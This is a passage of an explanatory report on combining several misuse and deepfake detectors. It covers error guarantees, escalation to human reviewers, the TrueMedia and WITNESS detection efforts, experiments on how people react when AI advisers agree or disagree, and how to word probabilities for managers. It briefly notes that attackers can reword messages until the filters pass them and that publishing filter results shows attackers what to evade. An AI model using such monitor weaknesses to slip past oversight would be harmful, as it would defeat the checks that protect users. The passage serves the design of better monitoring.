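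An overall guarantee can also make the verdicts look more reliable than they are. If 60% of items get one label and 40% get both, all the errors fall in the first group, because a set containing both labels is never wrong. An overall error rate of 5% then means that 8.3% of the single-label verdicts are wrong (5 / 60). In one of the tests by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, no setting gave a single label to more than about 40% of items, so people would have had to examine at least about 60%.

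#### Limiting errors among the verdicts

The company cares most about how often the verdicts it acts on are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guarantee from one about sets of labels. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide one for AI judges that choose the better of two texts. Their method works like this:

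1. People label a sample, 500 comparisons in the main test.
2. Starting from a very strict confidence threshold, the system counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
3. It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as this limit stays below the target.
4. On new comparisons, it accepts a cheap judge's answer if the judge's confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise it tries a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, it gives no verdict.

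The upper limit protects against lucky samples. If 2 of 50 verdicts above a threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the 90% upper limit is 10.3%, too high for a target of 10%. With 4 wrong out of 100, the observed rate is the same but the limit falls to 7.8%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts with a target of 90% agreement with people. They repeated the test with 1,000 random divisions of the data:

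| Method | Comparisons given a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges if at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without an upper limit | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges in stages, with upper limits | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The judge's stated confidence was a poor basis for a threshold, as it is for many filters. The researchers got a better measure by showing the model examples of five people's preferences, one person at a time, and checking whether its answers changed. On another dataset, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. The method still left 44% of the summary comparisons without a verdict.

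Other systems try to resolve some doubts before they involve a person. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is uncertain and declines to answer only if it is still uncertain afterward. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first makes a shortlist and picks one answer only if it can certify the choice. A shortlist is useful when a verdict has several possible labels, since a reviewer who sees "phishing or malware" can start by checking for those two.

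Escalation can also catch some wrong answers that all the detectors agree on. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), language models debated exam questions and the system combined their stated probabilities with a linear pool. Across eight subjects, 81.9% of the debates that ended in agreement on a wrong answer still had more than one answer in the conformal set, so the system would have escalated them. A simple confidence threshold can catch as many, but it doesn't give the reviewer a list of alternatives.

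#### What the guarantees assume

Conformal methods assume that the labelled examples and the new items are exchangeable, meaning that any order would have been equally likely. A new kind of misuse breaks this assumption, and so does an attacker who rewords messages until they pass. The company then can't rely on the guarantee until it has fresh labels.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee is also about agreement with human labels. If the labellers and the filters make the same mistakes, the verdicts can meet the target and still be wrong. It applies to the average across verdicts, so with a 10% error rate, almost all the errors could fall on students of network security. With the setting used in the test, the guarantee also allows up to one sample in ten to produce a threshold that misses the target.

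None of these guarantees covers what the reviewer decides. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* marks uncertain items for human review, but its experiments don't include that review. The company has to measure its reviewers' error rates separately.

### How deepfake checkers handled disagreement

Journalists have to decide quickly whether a video is real, and several projects have tried to give them one answer from many detectors. An early example was Assembler, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which combined detectors of manipulated media so that each could offset the others' weaknesses. Partnership on AI discussed Assembler in 2020 and noted that combining detectors still left the problem of telling users how often the result was wrong and what had determined it.

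TrueMedia.org took the idea to a much larger public. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni founded it as a nonprofit, with money from the Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, to help identify deepfakes during the 2024 elections. It opened its free tool to media organisations in April 2024 and to the public in September. Users could submit a file or a link to a social media post, and TrueMedia ran its own and its partners' detectors to check for manipulated faces, AI-generated images, visual noise and altered or cloned voices.

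The review *TrueMedia.org is the easiest way to spot deepfakes in 2024* describes the tool's results page, which showed a confidence score for each method and one overall verdict, such as "substantial evidence" or "little evidence" of manipulation. When methods contradicted each other, the reviewer sometimes got a verdict of "uncertain".

Etzioni put the tool's accuracy at about 90% across images, video and audio, according to GeekWire's *With elections looming, TrueMedia releases AI deepfake detector for journalists*. Miraflow AI, a company that published an account of the technology, reports that on videos from users the tool's accuracy was above 90%, about 92% of its flags were correct, and it caught about 75% of fakes. If accuracy was close to 90%, these figures imply that about a third of the videos were fake and that the tool flagged about 3% of the genuine ones. In a newsroom where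 only 1% of videos are fake, about 20% of the same tool's flags would be correct. Users also need to know how often the tool answers "uncertain", because it can raise its accuracy by declining to judge hard cases.

TrueMedia closed its service in January 2025, after analysing more than 60,000 items, and released its code. Etzioni said that the expected "tsunami of disinformation" had not come, as GeekWire reported in *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*. He later told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service was also a factor. Georgetown University announced that it would continue the project, and according to TrueMedia's own history, the university stepped in during December 2025. People can request access to a beta of the new version.

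Other services rely on people as well as detectors to reach a verdict. In Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues' *GODDS*, a system built at Northwestern University, a person works with a group of detectors to produce a report on each item. More than 50 journalists have submitted material to it. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious items from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts.

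Even these experts often can't give a firm answer. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the force's cases produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor recordings or detectors trained on the wrong kind of material. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe a case in which journalists in Mexico ran an original photo and a deepfake through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original. The force's experts, who had better tools, reached a conclusive answer. In another case, the experts' own tools disagreed about an image. They traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style, and concluded that the image was authentic.

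WITNESS used these cases to write the TRIED benchmark, a checklist for judging detection tools. It covers performance in real conditions, clear explanations, access for the intended users, fairness, durability, and how well a tool works alongside other ways of checking. WITNESS also recommends more detailed language than "real" or "fake".

### A split is different from having no competent detector

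Some of the WITNESS cases were uncertain because good detectors disagreed, and others because no detector suited the material. For example, a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan contained different sound frequencies from the speech in the detectors' training data. A video said to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was so poor in quality that detection tools were useless.

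*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. In "ambiguity rejection", a system declines to classify an item because it can't reliably tell the categories apart for that kind of item. In "novelty rejection", it declines because the item is too unlike its training data.

If a company has measured its detectors on similar items, it can calculate the probability that an item is fake when they disagree. The measured error rates no longer apply to unfamiliar material. TrueMedia's *FAQ* warns that heavily edited videos can trigger a suspicious verdict because the detectors look for discontinuities, which quick cuts create. Suppose a detector flags 75% of fakes and 3% of ordinary genuine videos, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 25. If it flags half of the genuine videos with many quick cuts, the ratio for those videos is only 1.5,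 and a flag is very weak evidence that a video is fake.

Several detectors may all react to the same cuts, so the company can't rely on disagreement to reveal this problem. Before running the panel, it needs to check each item separately for properties such as language, length, sound quality, resolution and number of cuts. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems in which such a check works independently of the classifier and stops unsuitable items from reaching it.

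The two cases also need different follow-up. When detectors disagree, a more accurate detector or a reviewer with more context may resolve the disagreement. When no detector can reliably judge the item, the verdict should be "could not be checked", similar to BI-RADS category 0, and the detectors' scores should not count as evidence. Journalists can then look for a better copy, other footage of the same event, satellite images or witnesses.

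### Objections to "uncertain"

A developer can overuse the "uncertain" verdict, reaching almost any accuracy target by declining to decide enough cases. In *From Debate to Decision*, the system escalated most legal questions. Reporting the share of items that get a verdict next to the error rate makes this overuse visible. The cost rule also limits it, because the company should call a message uncertain only when a review costs less than the expected cost of deciding without one.

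Another is that people may hear "uncertain" as "probably guilty". The evidence so far is more about conflicting results than the word itself. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes an experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists used deepfake detectors. When a detector contradicted their other checks, they often became less sure, and some grew suspicious of other people in the scenario. But removing the middle category would force the system to call an item fake or genuine on weak evidence, and the journalists sometimes relied too heavily on a detector when their other checks were inconclusive. The company can reduce the harm by deciding in advance what happens to an uncertain case. For the network question, the account could stay open, with no mark on the user's record, until a reviewer has read the conversation.

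Reviewers may also get more cases than they can handle. If they can read only 100 messages in every 10,000, the 243 in the blind-spot example will create a growing backlog, and leaving misuse in a queue for weeks is much the same as missing it. When reviewers are scarce, each review has a greater downside because it displaces another. If the weight given to that downside triples, the thresholds for review move from 5% and 90% to 15% and 70%. In this example, that would not shorten the queue, since messages with two or three flags have probabilities of 35% and 42%, which are still between the thresholds.

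Once reviewers working through the queue have spotted the homework questions in the blind spot, the developers can fix the filters to clear such questions. Three flags would then again be strong enough evidence for suspension, and only the 70 or so messages with two flags would still need a reviewer.

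## What people do when they see detectors agree or disagree

When the question about network traffic reaches a manager or a reviewer, the company can show its verdict alone or with the filters' results (two flags and one clear). The results might help that person catch a wrong verdict, but they might also make a correct verdict look doubtful or a wrong one look certain. Experiments with people who received advice from several sources give some idea of what to expect.

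### Why accurate panels often look divided

A company that adds detectors to its panel will see more disagreement, even if every detector is good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much more. They assume K advisers who answer the same yes-or-no question independently, each with the same probability p of being right. They call the panel split only if at least two advisers are on each side, because a lone dissenter may simply have made a mistake. With q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is:

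**P(split) = 1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q)**

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one adviser is wrong, and the second is the chance that at most one is right. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits on about 61% of questions.

As the panel grows, a correct majority and a split both become almost certain, but at different speeds. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a near-unanimous panel by roughly p, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4pq). The two factors are equal when p is 0.8. If the advisers are less accurate than that, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority:

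| Accuracy of each adviser | Smallest panel for which a split is at least as likely as a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 75% | 32 |
| 80% or more | none |

A panel can be split and still be right, so passing this point doesn't mean that the panel has failed. A panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time is both split and right on 89% of questions.

The company's three filters can't split in this sense, because a split needs at least two votes on each side, but a manager may well wonder about a single dissenting filter too. In the reference example, the filters disagree on about 1,440 of the 10,000 messages, and all but 27 of those are harmless. Ten filters of the same quality would disagree on about 40% of messages. Shared errors usually make a panel look more united. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers. The panels split on 95% of questions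 when the advisers were independent, and on 63% or 82.5% when their errors were correlated, depending on the strength of the correlation.

Although splits are normal, a narrow one should still lower confidence. Before anyone sees the vote, the majority of 14 independent advisers with 70% accuracy has a 93.8% chance of being right. That figure is an average over every possible vote, including lopsided ones such as 12 to 2. If the vote turns out to be 8 to 6, six of the eight votes cancel against the six opposing ones. What remains is the evidence of two advisers who agree, and the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5%. In general, for a lead of d votes:

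**P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)**

A 10 to 4 vote gives 99.4%. The formula depends on the margin of the vote, not the size of the panel, so a 3 to 2 vote counts exactly as much as one adviser's opinion.

The formula averages over majorities for either answer, so it can greatly overstate the chance that a majority for a rare answer is right. If each filter is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a 2 to 1 majority a 90% chance of being right. But in the reference example, two flags and one clear mean only a 26% chance of misuse, because misuse is rare.

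Sasahara and colleagues collected no data from people. They assume that seeing detectors disagree more often will not increase people's trust in a correct majority and will probably reduce it. They leave this assumption for others to test.

### When advisers disagree

Psychologists studied conflicting human advice long before people could consult several AI systems. In *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, Budescu and Rantilla (2000) looked at a decision-maker who gets probability forecasts from several equally good experts. The decision-maker is less confident in the combined forecast when the experts' forecasts differ more.

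People also dislike conflict between sources for its own sake. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) reports three studies comparing two sources that contradicted each other with two that agreed on a vague message containing the same information. People generally preferred the vague sources and found the contradictory ones less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, however, people were almost evenly divided in their preference.

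*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* suggests that people's dislike of conflicting estimates depends on what the alternative is. When participants chose between a gamble with an agreed 25% to 75% chance of success and one for which one source gave 25% and another gave 75%, they strongly avoided the second. When they compared each gamble with a smaller but certain sum instead, they treated the two gambles alike. A manager normally sees one display, with no vaguer version to compare it with, so the reaction to conflicting filters may be milder than Smithson's results suggest.

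#### Second opinions

In the first experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw the predictions of an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw another person's answers, taken from groups who agreed with the AI on roughly 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

The second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) but more likely to reject it when it was right (under-reliance). Among participants whose second opinions agreed most often with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the reviews, the drop in over-reliance added about 3 points to overall accuracy and the rise in under-reliance removed about 4.6. Lu and colleagues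 found no significant change in accuracy. With effects of this size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time.

Second opinions affected people mainly when they conflicted with the AI, making people less likely to follow it whether or not it was right. A matching opinion did not make people more likely to follow the AI, and when the AI was wrong, it made them somewhat less likely to do so. In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model, although a person had written every one. The results were much the same.

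A serious weakness of these experiments is that most participants can't have read the reviews properly. The 20 reviews came to nearly 6,000 words, but the median participant in the first experiment finished in under three minutes. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used agreement as a quick guide to the AI's accuracy instead of working out which side was right. A hurried moderator may do the same, but the results are weak evidence of how a reviewer who reads each message carefully would behave.

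#### Panels of three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, varied the number of AI advisers people saw. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 260 of them took part in the main study. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants first answered on their own, then read the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, with short explanations, and gave a final answer. The advisers were decision trees, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

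Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers did not significantly affect predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

The votes of the five-adviser panels help explain why. People's final answers were more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks when the advisers split 4 to 1, but did not improve significantly in any task when they split 3 to 2. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the advice (the majority's answer, if there were five advisers) switched to it.

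| Task | One adviser | Five, split 3 to 2 | Five, split 4 to 1 | Five, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 30% | 74% | 88% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 21% | 38% | 67% |
| Dating | 43% | 28% | 42% | 65% |

A 3 to 2 majority persuaded fewer people than a single adviser did, although the two are equally strong evidence if advisers err independently. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion and too much information. But some of the caution may have been sensible, because advisers tend to split on harder cases, where their majority is less reliable. People who are nearly as accurate as a single adviser also have little to gain from a majority that is only as reliable as one.

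On a scale from 0 to 6, average confidence in income predictions fell from 3.79 to 3.17 after a 3-to-2 split and rose from 4.16 to 4.59 after a unanimous vote, which matches the pattern that Budescu and Rantilla describe.

### When advisers agree

Unanimous advice had a large effect on people whose own answer differed from it. This table covers the panels of three. The first two columns of figures show how often people gave up a wrong answer when the majority was right, and the last two show how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

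| Task | Gave up a wrong answer, 3 to 0 | Gave up a wrong answer, 2 to 1 | Kept a correct answer, 3 to 0 | Kept a correct answer, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people whose first answer was right abandoned it 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong and 51% of the time with a single wrong adviser. One participant explained that when the AI repeatedly gave a different view, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it."

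Following a unanimous panel was usually a good idea in this study because unanimous advice was more accurate than divided advice. Three independent advisers with 70% accuracy would be right about 93% of the time when they all agree. Following them does harm in the remaining cases, when only the person could catch the mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't choose which cases would produce a unanimous vote, so they can't fully separate the effect of seeing agreement from the effect of an easier case.

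Another 88 people saw the same kind of three-adviser panel, but the advisers had names, photographs and a conversational tone. These changes did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people followed the advice, although one participant complained, "The third agent, William, felt a bit pushy."

Repetition can reassure people even when all the answers come from one system. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed participants ten answers that a language model gave to the same question, and some took consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation." In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people cited ChatGPT repeating its answer as one reason they became more confident. Repeated answers from one model can be worth barely more than a single independent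 vote, so this confidence has little basis.

#### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI model gave three assessments of each car, based on the photographs, the technical details and both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, but only half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed, which made agreement useless as evidence that the verdict was right.

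| Separate assessments | What participants did | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed a correct verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Rejected a wrong verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed a correct verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Rejected a wrong verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People were more likely to accept the verdict, right or wrong, when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree had practically no effect. The researchers had predicted that the separate assessments would help most when they conflicted.

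Showing agreement still raised accuracy on those cars by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was a better judge than the participants. Even in the best condition, participants were right 66.9% of the time, while accepting every verdict would have made them right 75% of the time. Displaying agreement may help if a company wants people to follow a verdict that is usually better than their own judgment, but it makes people worse at their job if they are employed to catch the verdict's mistakes.

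In the main planned analysis, the overall benefit of showing the separate assessments fell just short of statistical significance. The contrast between agreement and disagreement was much clearer, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and the figures for wrong verdicts rest on only eight cars of each kind. Participants never learned which verdicts were right, so they couldn't discover that agreement didn't make a verdict more likely to be right. In most real panels, it does. Three flags from the company's filters are stronger evidence than two, even though the filters share a blind spot, but the difference may be far smaller than a manager would guess.

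#### Why the experiments differ

In the film-review experiments, disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, but agreement did not make them more likely to. In the car experiment, agreement made people more likely to follow the verdict, but disagreement had no effect. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people followed unanimous advice more often and divided advice less often. Differences in what the displays showed may explain much of this variation. When the second opinion on a film review disagreed, it contradicted the only recommendation on the screen, so participants had to choose between them. In the car experiment, the system had already combined the conflicting assessments into a verdict, and one of the two always matched it. Participants may have assumed that the system had dealt with the conflict.

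Showing a company's filter results beside a verdict is closer to the setup of the car experiment, so a count of "3 of 3" might make the verdict more persuasive, while "2 of 3" might not lead people to check it more carefully. This is a guess from three studies that also differ in their tasks, countries and participants.

### What to show beside the verdict

Participants in these experiments judged film reviews, car prices, incomes, reoffending and dates, not misuse, and nobody lost an account because of their answers. Half of the car prices were too high, whereas only 1% of the company's messages are misuse. Participants could also form a reasonable opinion of their own. A manager who doesn't understand a question about network traffic has less basis for questioning the filters, and might rely on a vote count even more. The results are a reason to be careful about each of the company's options,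 but they aren't enough to choose between them.

The simplest option is to show only the verdict. The company's estimate of 26% for the network question already accounts for two filters flagging it and one clearing it. A manager who also sees the split may count it twice, raising the estimate because most filters flagged the message or lowering it because one didn't. But a manager who sees only the verdict can't spot problems the estimate doesn't account for, such as both flags coming from filters that tend to flag any mention of networks.

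A second option is to add a vote count, but readers could easily mistake "2 of 3" for a 67% chance of misuse, more than twice the real figure. If the company shows the count, it should also show how often past messages with the same count turned out to be misuse. Sasahara and colleagues propose testing a display that gives the vote margin with an estimate of confidence and explains how often a good panel splits. Such a display might stop people from treating every split as a malfunction.

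The company could also show details only on request. In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 336 people, some participants could click a button for a second opinion. Only 34% to 39% of those who had the button ever used it. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but the difference could have been chance. The researchers compared 31 people who had asked, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, with similar people who had no button. Those who asked followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for those without the button, and their under-reliance didn't rise significantly. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance rose as before. The comparison is small, and people who ask for a second opinion may differ from others in ways the matching missed. A button keeps the screen simple, but the company can't rely on it as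 a safeguard if most people never press it.

The last option is to show details only when the filters disagree, which Mishra and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid the persuasive effect of agreement. But showing disagreement changed nothing in their results, so there is little reason to expect the details to help with split cases. Managers would also soon learn that a verdict without details means the filters were unanimous, and the persuasive effect could return. Mishra and colleagues therefore also suggest explaining the conflict and what it means for the verdict's reliability. For the network question, it might help to explain that the filter that cleared it rarely flags cyberattacks of any kind.

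#### The case for disclosure

There are good reasons to disclose the filters' results, whether or not they make the manager more accurate. If the company suspends a student's account, the student should be able to contest the decision, and whoever hears the appeal needs to know which filters flagged the message and what each was designed to detect. Someone also has to answer for the decision, and a manager who has only the verdict can't explain it. If the company keeps only verdicts, it also can't discover that one filter causes most of its wrongful suspensions.

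However, the experiments suggest that showing each detector's result may influence people without helping them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Publishing the results would also show attackers which filters they still have to get past.

Showing different people different information resolves much of this conflict. The company should keep every filter's results and give them to whoever handles appeals. Reviewers who resolve splits also need to see which filters disagreed and which policies each filter covers. For managers who only act on the verdict, the evidence favours a main screen that shows the verdict and its probability but no vote count, with the filters' results behind a button.

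One exception is a minority warning about something very serious. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping such a warning visible even when the system presents a single combined answer. If one filter flags a message as a possible request for help with a biological weapon and two others clear it, whoever acts on the verdict should know about that warning.

The company can test these choices on its own staff by randomly assigning managers to see the vote count or not, and giving them past messages for which it knows the right answer, including some with wrong verdicts. It should measure separately how often managers follow correct verdicts and how often they reject wrong ones, for both unanimous and split panels. Overall accuracy alone would be misleading, since in the car experiment it rose on the same cars for which people caught fewer errors. In that experiment, the share of wrong verdicts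 that people rejected fell from 37.5% to 25%. To detect a fall that large, the company would need about 215 decisions on wrong verdicts in each group, and more if each manager makes several of them.

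## Words, numbers and explanations in the verdict

The company has decided to send the network question to a reviewer, and it estimates a 26% chance that the message is misuse. It now has to put this into words that a manager will read correctly. It could give the manager the same evidence in three forms:

- **Error rates:** 1% of messages are misuse. Each filter flags 90% of misuse and 5% of harmless messages. Two of the three filters flagged this message.
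- **Counts:** Of every 10,000 messages, about 95 get flags from exactly two filters. About 24 of those 95 are misuse.
- **The answer:** Of 100 messages like this one, about 26 are misuse.

A manager who gets the error rates has to apply Bayes' rule. One who gets the counts only has to divide, and one who gets the answer doesn't have to calculate anything.

### Counts and percentages

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They show each number as part of a larger group, such as the 24 cases of misuse among the 95 messages with two flags. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* traces decades of research back to Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who found that people solved such problems far more often with counts than with percentages.

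Later studies confirmed the effect. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis of many experiments by McDowell and Jacobs. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested managers, and *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* also tested tree diagrams, which split a group into smaller and smaller parts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

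| Study | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Managers | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Tree study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree study, diagram | 22% | 60% |

Training can help even more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study in which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Only 21% worked it out correctly from percentages, but 87% could do so after learning to turn percentages into counts.

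Even with counts, most people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss found that many people turned the counts back into percentages before calculating. The company should therefore do the calculation itself. A manager who wants to know where the 26 comes from could open a tree that starts with 10,000 messages, splits them into 100 cases of misuse and 9,900 harmless messages, and ends with the 24 cases of misuse and 71 harmless messages that got two flags.

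These experiments tested whether people could work out an answer, so they are strong evidence against giving managers only error rates, but much weaker evidence on whether to write the finished answer as "26%" or "26 in 100". The better reason to prefer the count is that it specifies the group it refers to. A bare "26%" can be misread in the ways Schnell describes for AI-writing scores, such as being taken for the share of the text that is suspicious.

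### What readers take "likely" to mean

Many organisations prefer words to numbers, partly because a number can look more exact than it is. But readers attach different probabilities to the same word. One person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

Some organisations have tried to solve this with fixed scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has one. So do US intelligence agencies, whose scale appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The same word has a different range on each:

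| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | more than 90% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 90–95% |

Readers don't follow these scales reliably. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the intended probability. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham, the university where Budescu works, most people took "very likely", which means more than 90%, as about 70%.

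Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US intelligence scale on 924 people, most of them from outside the United States. Participants read sentences from intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one.

| Where the official numbers appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
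|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had the link clicked it, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. If a company defines its terms on a help page, most managers will probably never look at it.

People's best estimates varied much more for the negative terms "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (standard deviation about 21 percentage points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13). The choice between positive and negative wording can also change decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working than when its effect was described as "quite uncertain", although other people had given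 the two phrases the same numerical probability.

A 26% chance counts as "unlikely" on both the IPCC and the US intelligence scales. "Misuse is unlikely" would therefore be correct, but a manager might dismiss a message that is 26 times as likely to be misuse as the average one. "Possible misuse" might lead the manager to take the message too seriously. The intelligence scale is also too coarse for rare events, since its lowest term covers everything from 1% to 5%. If the company uses a probability word, it should put the number beside it.

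### Whether a range costs trust

The 26% is an estimate. Suppose the company's reviewers checked 100 past messages with the same filter results and found 26 cases of misuse. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 18% to 35%. The company might worry that managers who see this range will stop trusting the verdict.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, and some read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Adding a range lowered trust in the figure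 by 0.15 and barely affected trust in its source (0.03). The vague sentence lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21.

The word "estimated" on its own had no effect, apparently because people didn't notice it. The team also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

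Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. They cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future deaths trusted scientists less, but their own experiment with projected deaths again found only a minimal effect.

These studies measured trust in published statistics, not decisions about whether to suspend someone's account. They also suggest that readers may not make much use of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of a range, people did not rate the figure as significantly more or less uncertain. A manager may notice the range without thinking about what it implies. The company could add that the recommended action is the same at both ends. This is true of 18% and 35%, since the costs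 used earlier favour review between 5% and 90%.

### The chance of misuse and doubt about that chance

A manager can easily confuse the 26% with the uncertainty about it. The 26% is the chance that this message is misuse. The range shows how far off that figure could be because reviewers checked only 100 messages. If they checked 10,000 and found the same share of misuse, the range would shrink to between 25% and 27%, but the manager would know no more about whether this user was an intruder.

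The range also leaves out some kinds of doubt. If few of the 100 messages were about network security, 26% could be the wrong figure for this question even if the company measured the average precisely. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about a number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. Indirect uncertainty usually has to be explained in words.

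Senior readers of US intelligence reports were confused when one sentence gave both how likely an event was and how confident the analysts were, according to a paper from the US National Intelligence University, NIU (2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence and requires them to note the causes of their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge. The rule did not end the confusion, because agencies still disagreed about what "confidence" meant.

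For the network question, a reader could take "26% chance of misuse, low confidence" to mean either that the message is probably harmless or that the company has little idea whether it is. A plain sentence about what is wrong with the evidence would be clearer than a confidence label.

Some doubts should change the probability itself. NIU calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with "low confidence". Similarly, if a company calculates a 98% chance of misuse after three flags but has never measured its filters' shared errors, it should lower the 98% rather than report it and add that its confidence is low.

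### Scores, categories and human judgment

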